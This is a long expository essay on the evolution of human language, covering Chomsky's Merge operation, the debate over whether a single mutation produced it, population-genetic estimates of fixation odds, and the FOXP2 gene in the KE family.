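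1. Combine *the* with *apples* to get {the, apples}.
2. Combine *ate* with that set to get {ate, {the, apples}}.
3. Combine *the* with *boys* to get {the, boys}.
4. Combine the last two sets to get {{the, boys}, {ate, {the, apples}}}.

A full analysis would also mark tense and the type of each phrase.

Step 2 uses the set {the, apples} as a single item, like a word. The finished sentence can go into a larger one in the same way. Combining it with *that*, then *thinks*, then *Mary* gives "Mary thinks that the boys ate the apples", which could itself go inside a sentence about what Tom said. Each round adds a level, and although speakers eventually run out of memory or patience, the definition of Merge sets no limit on the number of rounds.

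A plain string, such as a phone number, has order but no levels. Birdsong can follow complex rules about which sound comes after which, but Bolhuis and colleagues know of no evidence that birds put groups of sounds inside other groups, as people do with words. A string can also grow without limit and without nesting. For example, a rule that lets one "very" follow another allows "a very, very, very old house" of any length. Merge differs in allowing unlimited depth, so unlimited length alone is not a sign of it.

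The interview *On the Evolution of Language* (Chomsky and Polychroniou, 2016) gives an example of why linguists believe sentences have nested levels. "Birds that fly instinctively swim" can mean that the birds fly by instinct or that they swim by instinct. When the adverb moves to the front, as in "instinctively, birds that fly swim", only the swimming can be instinctive, although *fly* is the nearer verb. In set notation, the rest of the sentence is {{birds, {that, fly}}, swim}. *Fly* is inside three sets and *swim* is inside only one, and English speakers connect the adverb to the less deeply nested verb. Chomsky says that children do this by about the age of three, the earliest age at which they can be tested.

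Merge can also combine a set with something already inside it. For example, combining {boys, {eat, what}} with its own *what* gives {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. The speaker pronounces only the first copy, as in "guess what boys eat", but the listener understands *what* as the thing eaten. Linguists call this displacement. They call the operation internal Merge when one item comes from inside the other, and external Merge when the two start out separate. Earlier theories of grammar needed extra rules for displacement, but Merge allows it without any, which is one of the better reasons to take the theory seriously.

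### The argument and its dates

Berwick and Chomsky (2010), in *The Biolinguistic Program*, drew an evolutionary conclusion from this, and they developed it in their book *Why Only Us* (2016). Their reasoning has five parts:

- Merge is the core of language. Words, speech sounds and the link to thought belong to other systems.
- Among living species, only humans have Merge.
- Merge has no halfway stage. Going from seven-word sentences to unlimited ones takes the same procedure as going from no sentences to unlimited ones.
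- Merge therefore appeared all at once, probably through a minor mutation in one person.
- That person used it for thinking. People connected it to speech only later, when it had spread through the group.

Estimates of the date vary. In 2010 Berwick and Chomsky suggested about 75,000 years ago, in a small East African group. Bolhuis and colleagues put the origin of language at 100,000 to 70,000 years ago. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace (2017), in their review of Berwick and Chomsky's book *Why Only Us*, report that it places the mutation between the first anatomically modern people, 200,000 years ago, and the departure from Africa 60,000 years ago, most likely about 80,000 years ago.

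Bolhuis and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking that language appeared recently. The earliest objects they accept as clearly symbolic are shell beads about 100,000 years old and the engraved ochre from Blombos. And children from every population learn any language equally well, which suggests that the capacity has not changed since it appeared.

These reasons point to different dates. A capacity that all living people share most likely existed before their ancestors separated, so a mutation 80,000 years ago has the same problem as Klein's. Chomsky moved towards an earlier date in the 2016 interview. He placed language in the mind before the San of southern Africa separated from other people, about 150,000 years ago or somewhat earlier by his estimate, and speech after the separation. MIT's *When did human language emerge?* describes a similar argument by the linguist Shigeru Miyagawa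 and colleagues, who conclude that the capacity existed by 135,000 years ago at the latest. On Jakobsson and colleagues' dates for the southern African split, the capacity would have to be more than 240,000 years old, and beads would then be little evidence of when it arose.

Berwick and Chomsky also expect a simple origin because the period was short. In the 2010 chapter they assume a sudden mutation and infer that the operation it produced must be simple. In the book they instead infer a sudden origin from the simplicity of Merge. The two ideas fit together well, but neither can be evidence for the other.

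### Merge and the rest of language

Berwick and Chomsky wrote in 2010 that the strongest version of their theory, in which Merge and efficient computation explain nearly all of grammar, was "very far from established". Even if it is right, Merge needs items to combine, which they call atoms of computation. These atoms are like words without sound, and on their account some existed before Merge did. They admit that nobody knows how humans acquired them. In MIT News' *Code of the humans*, Berwick says there is no explanation of where such concepts come from.

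The psychologists Michael Studdert-Kennedy and Herbert Terrace consider this the book's main flaw. They argue that by separating grammar from speech, Berwick and Chomsky leave themselves unable to explain how words arose or why anyone began to combine them. The objection shows that the origin of Merge and the origin of language are different events, and that a mutation could explain the first without explaining much of the second. It doesn't show that Merge evolved gradually.

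Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, describe language as a combination of abilities with separate histories. They examine three: learning to make new sounds, organising signals into a system, and wanting to share information. Songbirds, elephants and some bats, whales and seals can learn new sounds, for example, while apes, which are much more closely related to us, hardly can. They think modern biology has made single-mutation accounts untenable, and that the abilities developed over hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions, even if people combined them into full language only recently.

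Their most interesting evidence comes from deaf children who grow up without a sign language and make up their own gestures, known as homesign. Working alone, these children combine gestures in a consistent order, usually with the object before the action, as in "grape-eat". Their systems also show some hierarchical structure. The children don't settle on a stable vocabulary until they meet other signers, as happened in Nicaragua in the 1980s when schools brought homesigners together. Other features appeared only when younger children learned from the first group. For example, the first signers tended to show a ball's path and its bouncing in one gesture, but later signers used a separate sign for each and could recombine them.

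This is good evidence that culture builds much of what we call grammar. It is less damaging to Merge itself, because if a child with no language to copy puts gestures into a hierarchy, Chomsky can reasonably say that the child was born with the means to do so. Arnon and colleagues also describe captive baboons that copied visual patterns from one another for rewards. The patterns became more orderly over successive rounds, but they were not sets within sets, the kind of structure Merge produces.

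It remains hard to test whether only humans have Merge. Arnon and colleagues say it is still unclear which abilities behind linguistic structure are specially developed in humans. In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky leave it uncertain whether Neanderthals had language. If Neanderthals did, and hadn't acquired it through interbreeding, the mutation behind Merge did not happen late. Marc Hauser, who has written with both men and likes much of the book, doubts that anyone can test its ideas, because animal abilities are too limited to compare with ours and the fossil record either provides no evidence or is too recent.

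### The dispute over half a Merge

The argument depends on the claim that Merge has no halfway stage. In the book, Berwick and Chomsky write that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". The linguists Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx say it is a fallacy to infer from this that a single mutation produced Merge.

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Merge describes what the mind computes, but mutations alter the machinery, and an operation that has no parts in the theory can depend on a brain mechanism with hundreds of parts, each with its own history. Martins and Boeckx add that the reasoning behind a single mutation for Merge would also imply a single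 mutation for counting or for walking on two legs, because half-counting and half-walking are as hard to picture as half of Merge.

The four steps of the example show how a halfway stage might look. At step 3 the speaker has to keep {ate, {the, apples}} in mind while putting together {the, boys}. Someone who could hold only one finished set at a time could build "Mary ate the apples" by adding one word at each step, but could not build "the boys ate the apples". Many small improvements in memory could take a speaker from the first sentence to the second. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* argues that Berwick and Chomsky use one term, Merge, for three separate properties: pairing two items, reusing the result and moving an item. A mind that could pair two words but not reuse the pair could build "ate apples" but nothing longer.

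Chomsky answers the memory example by distinguishing what people know from how well they use it. A person who can't multiply large numbers in their head may still know how multiplication works. By that standard, the speaker with the poor memory already has Merge. But if every limited ability to nest counts as full Merge with a poor memory, the definition rules out a halfway stage, so we can't infer from its absence how many mutations it took before people could use sentences like ours. The mind that pairs words only once is harder for him to explain this way, though he can fairly reply that nobody has direct evidence that such a stage existed.

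Martins and Boeckx also sketched a possible history in two steps, with external Merge first and internal Merge later. They argued that external Merge accounts for nested links between words, as in "the cat the dog chased escaped", where "the dog chased" sits between "the cat" and "escaped". Internal Merge, in their view, accounts for links that cross. In the Swiss German for "we helped Hans paint the house", both nouns come before both verbs, and lines drawn from each noun to its verb would cross. Crossing links need a more powerful grammar and more memory, which would make internal Merge a plausible later addition.

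Berwick and Chomsky replied the same day in *All or nothing* (2019), mostly about this sketch, and raised serious objections to the two-step history. They pointed out that the ranking of grammars by power applies to rules for strings, whereas Merge forms unordered sets. They also showed that internal Merge occurs in everyday sentences with nested links, such as "where are you going". Finally, they argued that external Merge takes more searching than internal Merge, because the speaker may need to look through the whole vocabulary rather than only inside one existing set.

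Berwick and Chomsky also reply, less convincingly, that external and internal Merge are each more complicated than plain Merge, because each is Merge with a condition attached, and that getting from the two to Merge would take a further step. But external and internal Merge together do everything Merge does, so a person who had both would gain nothing from that step. A shorter description also doesn't make an ability more likely to evolve first. "Can walk any distance" is shorter than "can walk up to a mile", but an animal's descendants are likely to manage the mile first.

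Berwick and Chomsky accept their critics' main objection. They write that the formal simplicity of an operation need not match the number of evolutionary steps behind it, and that they never thought otherwise. They also accept that many steps came before Merge, but repeat that Merge itself emerged in one. They set aside the question of how the brain carries out Merge, saying that their book contains a proposal that Martins and Boeckx didn't challenge. That leaves the objection unanswered, because it was about the brain. Martins and Boeckx had also said that the two-step history was only an illustration, so refuting it does not justify inferring a single evolutionary step from Merge's formal simplicity.

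Berwick and Chomsky can still argue that one last mutation completed a mechanism that had been developing for a long time. This is possible, and they are right that small genetic changes can have large effects. They give the example of sticklebacks, fish that have or lack pelvic spines depending on a mutation in a genetic switch. But the fish without spines live in lakes and descend from sea fish that had them, so the mutation turned off an existing structure, which is easier than making a new one. Martins and Boeckx say they know of no new behaviour that came from a single mutation.

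A small final step would also give little support to the larger claim that a small change in the brain can produce a great jump in capability. MIT News quotes Chomsky as saying that "there was probably a very small change which had large effects". If hundreds of earlier changes had prepared the way, the last one was small only because the earlier ones had already produced most of what language needs.

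### Thought first or communication first

A mutation begins in one person, and a person who alone had language would have had nobody to talk to. Berwick and Chomsky avoid this difficulty by supposing the first person with Merge didn't talk. *The Social Origin of the Concept of Truth* quotes a passage in which Chomsky names this person Prometheus. Prometheus could plan and reason better than others and so, with luck, left more children, some of whom inherited the mutation. Once enough people had Merge, they had a reason to connect it to speech or gesture. Berwick and Chomsky think making this connection may have needed no genetic change, since people could have worked it out with abilities they already had. de Boer and colleagues have calculated the odds that such a mutation would arise and spread.

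Berwick and Chomsky return to displacement for evidence that thought came first. In "guess what boys eat", the speaker has two copies of *what* in mind but pronounces only one. This saves the speaker effort but leaves the listener to find the gap where the other copy belongs, which they describe as a hard problem for computer programs that analyse sentences. They conclude that language favours efficient computation over easy communication. The example doesn't really help decide between the two accounts, because communication has to be easy for speakers too, and leaving out what a listener can work out is a normal way to communicate efficiently. The saving also matters mainly when someone is speaking or signing, since silent thought involves no pronunciation.

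They also note that sign languages have much the same structure as spoken ones, and that people use language mostly to talk to themselves. The structure of sign languages counts against theories that tie grammar to the voice, but signing is also communication. How adults use language today is a poor guide to why it first spread. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace accept that adults may use language mainly for thinking, but believe that this kind of thinking grew out of spoken words.

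In their own account, babies share feelings with their mothers within the first six months, then learn to attend to the same things as other people, and only after that learn words. They draw on the linguist Derek Bickerton to explain how words evolved. He proposed that *Homo erectus* scavengers needed to tell others about a carcass that was out of sight, which they couldn't do with a call tied to what was in front of them. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, likewise argues that language evolved over millions of years, mainly for communication. He points out that hearing a word activates the brain structures that code its meaning. However, this is true of people who grew up hearing speech, so it doesn't settle which came first.

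Each side explains a different part of language better. The scavenging account gives a reason for words, but scavengers who needed a word for a distant carcass had little need for sentences inside sentences. Berwick and Chomsky cite a survey in which Szabolcs Számadó and Eörs Szathmáry found that most theories of language origins fail to explain why ordinary animal signals wouldn't have been enough. But Berwick and Chomsky's own proposal, that language improved planning, does not explain where the words came from.

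A combination of the two seems at least as plausible as either. If people already exchanged words in short strings, the first person with Merge could have talked to others, who would have missed the nesting but understood many of the words. This view does not require a long period in which people had language but never spoke it. Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace come close to this view when they accept that Merge simplifies grammar and that language developed rapidly at the end. But it does require a simple early language, which Berwick and Chomsky say there is no room for.

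Chomsky has since offered an argument for the silent period, based on work by the linguist Riny Huijbregts. Click consonants occur almost only in San languages, so he infers that the San and other people separated before either group had begun to speak, and that each group later connected language to sound in its own way. But Zulu and Xhosa, which belong to an unrelated family, borrowed clicks from neighbouring languages. The ancestors of the San could likewise have added clicks to a language they already spoke. It is also possible that everyone else once had clicks and lost them.

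### Vyshedskiy's two children

Andrey Vyshedskiy, a neuroscientist at Boston University, has a different solution to the problem of the lone mutant. He supposes that there were at least two mutants, and calls this the Romulus and Remus hypothesis. *Recursive language and modern imagination were acquired simultaneously 70,000 years ago* (RIO Journal, 2019) summarises it.

Vyshedskiy starts from an ability he calls prefrontal synthesis, the deliberate combining of remembered objects into a new mental picture. Understanding "the dog on the cat's back" takes this ability as well as knowledge of the words. He argues that children acquire it only if they take part in conversations with nested language while they are young. Neuroscience News' *Recursive language and modern imagination were acquired simultaneously 70,000 years ago* puts the age limit at about five. No adult spoke to earlier human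 children in nested language, and if their prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, matured by age two, they would have had too little time to acquire the ability anyway.

Vyshedskiy proposes that a mutation slowed the development of this region in two or more children who grew up together. Over years of talking to each other, they invented the first nested expressions, such as words for where one thing is in relation to another, and they later taught these to their own children. According to his mathematical model, the slower development and the new way of talking had to arrive within several generations of each other. Slower development alone would have been harmful because it leaves children reckless for longer, so the mutation would have died out.

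In Vyshedskiy's hypothesis, the mutants have someone to talk to, and culture is part of the cause. Two children could plausibly have had the same new mutation, since siblings could have inherited it from a parent who had no such playmate. The weak point is that the children then had to invent nested language, though only its beginnings. The first Nicaraguan signers had modern brains and many companions, yet later children had to develop important parts of the grammar. The hierarchy in homesign makes it conceivable that two children could invent the beginnings, but homesigners have modern brains, and nobody has observed two children doing this without them.

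There is also no direct evidence that a particular mutation slowed the development of the prefrontal cortex and spread 70,000 years ago, and fossils don't record the age at which that region matured. Vyshedskiy cites the lion-man, an ivory figure from Germany with a human body and a lion's head, as proof that its maker could combine objects in the mind. He is probably right, but RIO Journal dates the figure to 37,000 years ago, so it shows that people had the ability by then, not that they acquired it 33,000 years earlier.

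Vyshedskiy's *How one small tribe conquered the world 70,000 years ago* (August 2026) is more cautious. It focuses on genetic evidence that a small population expanded rapidly across Eurasia between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago and more gradually within Africa. For instance, most men outside Africa carry Y chromosomes descended from a single lineage of about 70,000 years ago. The abstract presents a leap in language only as a possible reason for this success, and does not mention a mutation or the two children.

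The new support for the leap comes from living people with language deficits, among whom Vyshedskiy and his colleagues report three distinct levels of language comprehension. He suggests that the tribe moved from the middle level, at which people can combine a noun with a colour or a size, to full syntax. If so, there was a stage between single words and unlimited grammar, which contradicts Berwick and Chomsky. But the points at which language development can stop today need not match the stages our ancestors passed through.

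The genetic evidence can show that one population spread, but not whether its members had better language, weapons or luck. Like Klein's mutation, a leap 70,000 years ago does not explain why Khoe-San languages have full syntax.

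## The odds that one mutation of large effect arose and spread

Berwick and Chomsky also argue for a single mutation because of the timing. In Martins and Boeckx's summary, symbolic behaviour appeared too soon after modern anatomy for several mutations to have arisen and spread in between. De Boer and colleagues were the first to turn this argument into a calculation.

De Boer's team took the scenario as stated, in which one person has a mutation that produces Merge, Merge helps that person think, and everyone has the mutation within about 100,000 years. They calculated the probability that a mutation with a benefit of a given size arises, and the probability that it reaches fixation once it has arisen. The probability of the whole scenario is the product of the two.

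### Whether the mutation would spread

For a new mutation in one person, the team's formula for the chance of fixation is:

P = (1 − e^(−2*s*/(2+*s*))) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*/(2+*s*)))

Here *N* is the effective population size and *s* the selection coefficient. In a population of thousands, the denominator is very close to 1 for any mutation with a noticeable benefit, so the chance of fixation is approximately 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2+*s*)). This gives about 1 per cent for *s* = 0.01, 9 per cent for *s* = 0.1 and 49 per cent for *s* = 1. An *s* of 1 means that carriers have twice as many children as other people. The team went no higher because prehistoric parents could raise only a limited number of children, regardless of their intelligence.

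Even a mutation that doubles a carrier's number of children disappears about half the time, since the first carrier may die young or pass on only the other copy of the chromosome. If the mutation survives, its numbers double every generation while it is rare, so one copy could become 8,000 in 13 generations, or less than 400 years. De Boer and colleagues therefore accept that neither the chance of spreading to the whole population nor the time it takes is an obstacle to the single-mutation view.

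The older formula in Kimura (1962), *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gives a probability of fixation up to twice as high because it includes half as much random change from one generation to the next. That difference is tiny compared with the differences in how often mutations of each size arise.

The 49 per cent figure assumes that one copy of the mutation is enough to produce Merge. If the mutation were recessive, a person would need two copies, one from each parent, and the chance of fixation would be far lower. Kimura derived an approximate chance of √(2*s*/(π*N*)) for a recessive mutation. With *s* = 0.1 and *N* = 10,000, that is about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 11 when a single copy brings the benefit. People with two copies are very rare at first, so the allele has to become more common by luck before selection can do much to spread it. Even when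 the new allele makes up 1 per cent of all copies of the gene in the population, only about 1 person in 10,000 has two of them.

The calculation also assumes that Merge is useful to the only person who has it. De Boer and colleagues modelled the alternative, in which the benefit grows as the mutation becomes more common, as it might if Merge were useful mainly for talking to others who have it. The first carriers then gain almost nothing, and the odds of fixation fall sharply, even if the eventual benefit is large. So Berwick and Chomsky have a good reason to insist that the first person with Merge used it for thinking.

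The model probably exaggerates this problem, because it makes the benefit depend on how common the mutation is in the whole population, whereas people talk mostly to their families. On average, half of the first carrier's children would inherit the mutation, and they could talk to one another while it was still very rare elsewhere, much like the two children in Vyshedskiy's hypothesis.

### Whether the mutation would arise

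To estimate how often beneficial mutations of each size arise, the team used a theory that the geneticist Allen Orr published in 2003. Orr imagined ranking all the variants of a genome by how many offspring they bring. Natural selection has already worked on any living species for a long time, so the existing version should be near the top of the ranking, with only a few possible changes that would improve on it. These few are the extreme end of a much larger set. For most familiar distributions, including the bell curve, values beyond a high threshold follow an exponential curve:

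p(*s*) = αe^(−α*s*)

The average benefit is 1/α. De Boer and colleagues set α at 30, so the average beneficial mutation brings 3.3 per cent more offspring. Because the curve is exponential, each increase of 0.1 in *s* makes a mutation about 20 times rarer. Nine such increases separate *s* = 0.1 from *s* = 1, so the probability density at *s* = 1 is e^(−27) times that at *s* = 0.1, or about two trillionths of it.

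A mutation with *s* = 1 is five times as likely to reach fixation as one with *s* = 0.1, which makes up very little of the difference:

| Benefit (*s*) | Chance of fixation once it has arisen | How often it arises, relative to *s* = 0.1 | How often it arises and reaches fixation, relative to *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.0025 | 0.006 |
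| 1 | 49% | 2 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

The table compares single mutations, but it takes ten mutations with an effect of 0.1 to match one with an effect of 1. De Boer's team therefore simulated the whole process. They drew successful mutations at random, in the proportions that the two formulas imply, and added up the benefits until the total passed 1. They ruled out a single step. Passing 1 took a moderate number of mutations, and in almost every run at least one had an effect between 0.1 and 0.4.

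According to the formulas, successful mutations have an average *s* of about 6.5 per cent, so it takes about 16 of them to reach a total of 1. Only about 3 in 100 beneficial mutations reach fixation, so roughly 500 would have to arise to produce those 16. About 20 trillion would have to arise to produce a single successful mutation with an *s* of 1 or more.

In *The Siege of Paris*, published in *Inference*, Berwick and Chomsky cite in their own defence Orr's finding that the first step in a gene's adaptation may have the largest effect. This is a good argument against the view that evolution takes only tiny steps, and de Boer's simulation also produces some large ones. But even with a large first step, the adaptation still takes several steps.

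### How reliable the exponential curve is

Nobody has measured the effects of a random sample of new beneficial mutations in humans. De Boer and colleagues estimated α from a small set of measurements that Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues had made on an RNA virus. The best fit was 37 or 53, depending on the statistical method, but they chose 30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. A virus is a poor guide to the human brain, but the estimate would have to be very wrong to make a mutation with *s* = 1 plausible. For even one in 20 beneficial mutations to have an effect that large, α would have to be about 3, and the average beneficial mutation would then give its carriers a third more children.

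The best measurements of the selection coefficient, *s*, in humans are far below 1. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tracked allele frequencies in 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome over the last 10,000 years. The median coefficient was 0.86 per cent, less than a hundredth of an *s* of 1, and the range was 0.43 to 4.3 per cent. One immune-gene variant reached about 11 per cent for a time in northern Europe.

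Not all of these are new mutations, since about a third of the favoured variants were ancestral alleles and many others were old. But they suggest that α = 30 makes large mutations too likely. With a more realistic value, language might have taken dozens or hundreds of mutations to evolve instead of 16.

The shape of the curve is a bigger weakness than the value of α. An *s* of 1 is 30 times the average benefit, so the estimate depends on the curve's far tail, where few mutations fall. In *A General Extreme Value Theory Model for the Adaptation of DNA Sequences* (2008), Joyce, Rokyta and colleagues, including Orr, point out that large effects can be much more common than on an exponential curve, or that there can be an upper limit on their size. They call the biological arguments for preferring the exponential far from conclusive.

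The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. On the exponential curve with α = 30, about 1 beneficial mutation in 10 trillion has an *s* of 1 or more. On a heavier-tailed curve with the same average benefit, from the family that Joyce and colleagues describe (shape parameter κ = ½), the proportion is about 1 in 1,000. A single mutation of very large effect would still be unusual, but it could not be dismissed on probability alone.

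The little direct evidence favours an upper limit on how beneficial a mutation can be. Rokyta, Beisel and colleagues (2008), in *Beneficial Fitness Effects Are Not Exponential for Two Viruses*, studied nine mutations that helped one virus grow faster and 16 that allowed another to infect a new kind of bacterium. For both viruses, they rejected an exponential distribution of effects in favour of one with an upper limit. Below the limit, large effects seemed to be about as common as small ones. If humans are similar and their limit is below *s* = 1, a single mutation of that size is impossible, but the route to language could have had fewer and larger steps than de Boer's simulation suggests. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only 25 mutations in two viruses.

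Orr's theory also applies only to organisms that are already well adapted. *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes experiments on a bacterium in which an exponential distribution still fitted when the starting strain's fitness was 20 to 30 per cent lower. The theory makes no prediction for an organism that starts out very badly adapted, such as a virus facing a new host. De Boer and colleagues think the theory suits the origin of Merge because our ancestors already had rich mental abilities. But if Merge opened up a way of life to which those ancestors were badly adapted, large improvements may have been more likely.

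Many microorganisms do show the exponential pattern, but it may have a different cause. Barlukova and Rouzine (2021) show in *The evolutionary origin of the universal distribution of mutation fitness effect* that the pattern can develop over time in large populations, whatever the initial pattern of possible mutations. A good fit in microbes is therefore weak support for applying Orr's reasoning to small bands of early humans.

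So the odds of trillions to one are much less certain than the conclusion that a doubling of offspring is more likely to come from several mutations than from one. That conclusion holds unless very large benefits are far more common than on the exponential curve.

### More children and greater ability

De Boer and colleagues assumed the doubling, setting the total benefit at 1, because they thought a mutation with such momentous consequences must have brought an enormous advantage. If Merge brought only 10 per cent more children, a single mutation would be plausible in their model, since nearly one in five of the model's successful mutations have at least that large an effect. With *s* = 0.1 and the rule for spread at a steady rate, such a mutation could come close to fixation in about 200 generations, or 5,000 to 6,000 years.

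Berwick and Chomsky could reasonably accept the smaller figure, because they claim a single step only for Merge and don't need to attribute the whole benefit of language to it. But they could then no longer explain a sudden human success by Merge's immediate effect on survival and reproduction.

A mutation with a modest effect on reproduction could still have made a large gain in capability possible thousands of years later, because the model measures numbers of children, not what people can do. Someone who reasons much better than their neighbours may raise only slightly more children, since food, disease and the spacing of births all limit family size. The ability may become far more valuable once people have used it to accumulate tools and knowledge.

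Several of the variants with the highest selection coefficients in Akbari and colleagues' study are in immune genes. A variant that protects children from a common infection can spread quickly without giving anyone a new ability. We therefore can't infer the size of a gain in capability from the size of a gain in fitness.

In *Inference*, Berwick and Chomsky illustrate how a small change might produce a large gain in capability. They draw a shift register, a simple electronic circuit that passes items in one direction along a row of four memory cells. Adding a control line and some logic gates lets the items move back as well, which turns the circuit into a stack, where the last item in is the first one out. A system with a stack can put one phrase on hold while it deals with another inside it, as nested sentences require.

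They call the example "entirely notional", and say that nobody knows whether the brain contains shift registers. The example does show that a minor alteration can turn one kind of processor into a more powerful one. But the alteration is minor only because the memory cells are already there, and the new stack can still hold no more than four items. The example also doesn't establish whether one mutation could do the equivalent in a brain, or how many more children its carrier would have.

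### Why hindsight doesn't change the odds

A defender of the single-mutation hypothesis might say that the mutation's improbability doesn't matter. Only creatures with language can ask where language came from, so anyone who asks must belong to a species in which it evolved, however unlikely that was.

Only a species with language can ask how language evolved. This is a fair answer to someone who says language was too improbable to have evolved at all, but it doesn't help decide between one mutation and several, because either route produces a species that can ask the question. Suppose that, among a vast number of ape-like species, 1,000 acquired language through several mutations and one acquired it through a single mutation. All 1,001 could wonder about their origins, and each should put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favor of several mutations.

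Berwick and Chomsky want to explain why only humans have language, but this uniqueness gives little reason to prefer one freak mutation over a series of ordinary ones. If Merge required a freak mutation, we would expect few species to have it. A series of ordinary mutations could be just as rare if each was useful only to an animal that already had the earlier ones and lived in the right kind of group.

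### Several mutations in a short time

Hindsight would matter more if the time available were too short for several mutations. In Inference, Berwick and Chomsky now place the origin of the core of language between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, an earlier date than they gave in their book. That window still spans about 100,000 years, or 3,300 to 4,000 generations.

An allele with the average benefit in de Boer's model, 6.5 per cent, would take about 300 generations to come close to fixation. Sixteen such alleles spreading one after another would take 120,000 to 144,000 years, but they can spread at the same time if each has a small effect that adds to the rest. Losing one of them would then also matter less, because another mutation with a similar effect will probably arise.

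The ancient DNA shows that selection can act on hundreds of variants at once. However, Akbari and colleagues studied people whose diets, diseases and numbers changed greatly with farming, and selection on some variants changed direction. One variant, which makes people with two copies very vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent. Sixteen mutations for language would have spread quickly only if they had stayed useful.

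The model also leaves out how often beneficial mutations arise. If about 500 must arise for 16 to succeed, the population would need a new one every seven or eight generations. Nobody knows whether mutations that improve language arise that often. Variants that already exist in a population could shorten the wait, because selection can begin to favour them as soon as they become useful.

*Analysis of Mutation and Fixation for Language*, a short conference paper by de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, says that estimating the time required is still a challenge. But it concludes that even several mutations need not take long, provided that the population is not too large and selection remains constant.

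This undercuts Berwick and Chomsky's inference that a short period implies a single mutation, although the period could still have been short. De Boer and colleagues think that language is older than researchers used to believe, but they base this on archaeological evidence, not on their model. Someone who accepts all their calculations could still believe that language evolved after the split from the Neanderthals, through a dozen or more mutations within 100,000 years.

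## What FOXP2 does in speech and language

Until 2001, the mutations proposed in this debate were hypothetical. That year, FOXP2 became the obvious candidate for those who thought a genetic change had given humans language, because people with one damaged copy of the gene have serious trouble speaking.

### The KE family

In three successive generations of the KE family, who live in London, about half the children had great difficulty learning to talk, while their siblings talked normally. Girls were affected as often as boys. This pattern pointed to one faulty copy of a single gene outside the sex chromosomes. In *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities*, Fisher (2025) recalls that this was a surprise, because most researchers had expected speech disorders to have many causes acting together.

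In the late 1990s Fisher and his colleagues traced the fault to one region of chromosome 7. Nobody had yet finished sequencing the human genome, so they had to map the region's genes themselves. Studying a boy from another family, known as CS, sped up their search. He had similar difficulties, although his parents had none, and part of one of his copies of chromosome 7 had swapped places with part of chromosome 5. The break in chromosome 7 lay inside the region the team was searching, and it ran through a gene that nobody had described before.

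Cecilia Lai and colleagues, including Fisher, reported in 2001 that the KE family had a fault in the same gene, FOXP2. All 15 affected members had an A in place of a G at one position in one of their two copies. None of their unaffected relatives had this change, nor did a panel of unrelated people. Two different kinds of damage to one gene had led to similar disorders, which is strong evidence that the gene was responsible for them. Lai and colleagues concluded that children need two working copies of FOXP2 to learn to speak normally.

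### Speech, grammar or both

The affected relatives have childhood apraxia of speech, which is difficulty planning the rapid, coordinated mouth movements that speech requires. Their mistakes vary between attempts and get worse with longer, more complicated words. The problem lasts into adulthood, when it shows most clearly if they try to repeat a made-up word. They also have difficulty, to varying degrees, with grammar, writing and understanding what other people say.

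Researchers have disagreed about which of these problems comes first. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported that affected members of the family could not reliably mark plurals and tenses, and she suggested that they lacked a specific part of grammar. Five years later the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues tested the family more widely and found problems well beyond grammar. Affected members were poor at copying mouth movements even when no speech was involved, and their nonverbal IQ scores averaged 18 or 19 points below those of their unaffected relatives. Low intelligence can't explain the speech problems, because several affected members had normal nonverbal scores and still spoke very badly.

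The 2021 review *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* describes the underlying problem as a reduced ability to produce rapid sequences of movement. This might also lead to difficulties with grammar, since a child who can't pronounce word endings gets little practice using them. But affected family members also have trouble reading and understanding sentences, which requires no mouth movements. Perhaps the same brain circuits help order both movements and words.

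A later study of other families doesn't settle the matter, because it found speech and language problems almost equally common. Of 28 people from 17 families with various faults in FOXP2, Fisher reports that 88 per cent had apraxia of speech and 84 per cent had a language impairment. Seven had a severe language disorder but average nonverbal ability. The sequencing account still seems to fit the KE family better, because a fault confined to grammar would not stop anyone copying a mouth movement.

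The dispute affects which version of the late-mutation hypothesis FOXP2 could support. Klein proposed a change that brought rapid speech, and a gene for learning sequences of movement would fit that proposal well. It would give much less support to Berwick and Chomsky's proposal that the change produced Merge. They have themselves compared FOXP2 to the plans for a computer's printer rather than its processor.

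### How the gene works

FOXP2 contains instructions for making a transcription factor, not for speech. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA and makes the cell copy particular genes into messenger RNA more or less often. Cells use these copies to make proteins. The review *Globularity and language-readiness* (2014) describes the FOXP2 protein as working mostly by turning other genes down. It does so in combination with other proteins, and its effects can differ between kinds of cell.

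The FOXP2 protein is a chain of 715 amino acids. The forkhead domain, a section towards the far end, attaches to DNA. The KE mutation replaces the arginine at position 553, inside this domain, with a histidine. In laboratory cells, the altered protein attaches weakly to its usual DNA sequences and controls its target genes badly. Some of it also ends up outside the nucleus, where it can't reach those genes.

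FOXP2 is active in the lungs, gut, heart and pancreas as well as the brain, but people with one faulty copy rarely have symptoms outside the brain. Half the normal amount of the protein is apparently enough for other tissues but not for some brain cells. Nobody has reported a person with two faulty copies. Mice with two faulty copies die a few weeks after birth.

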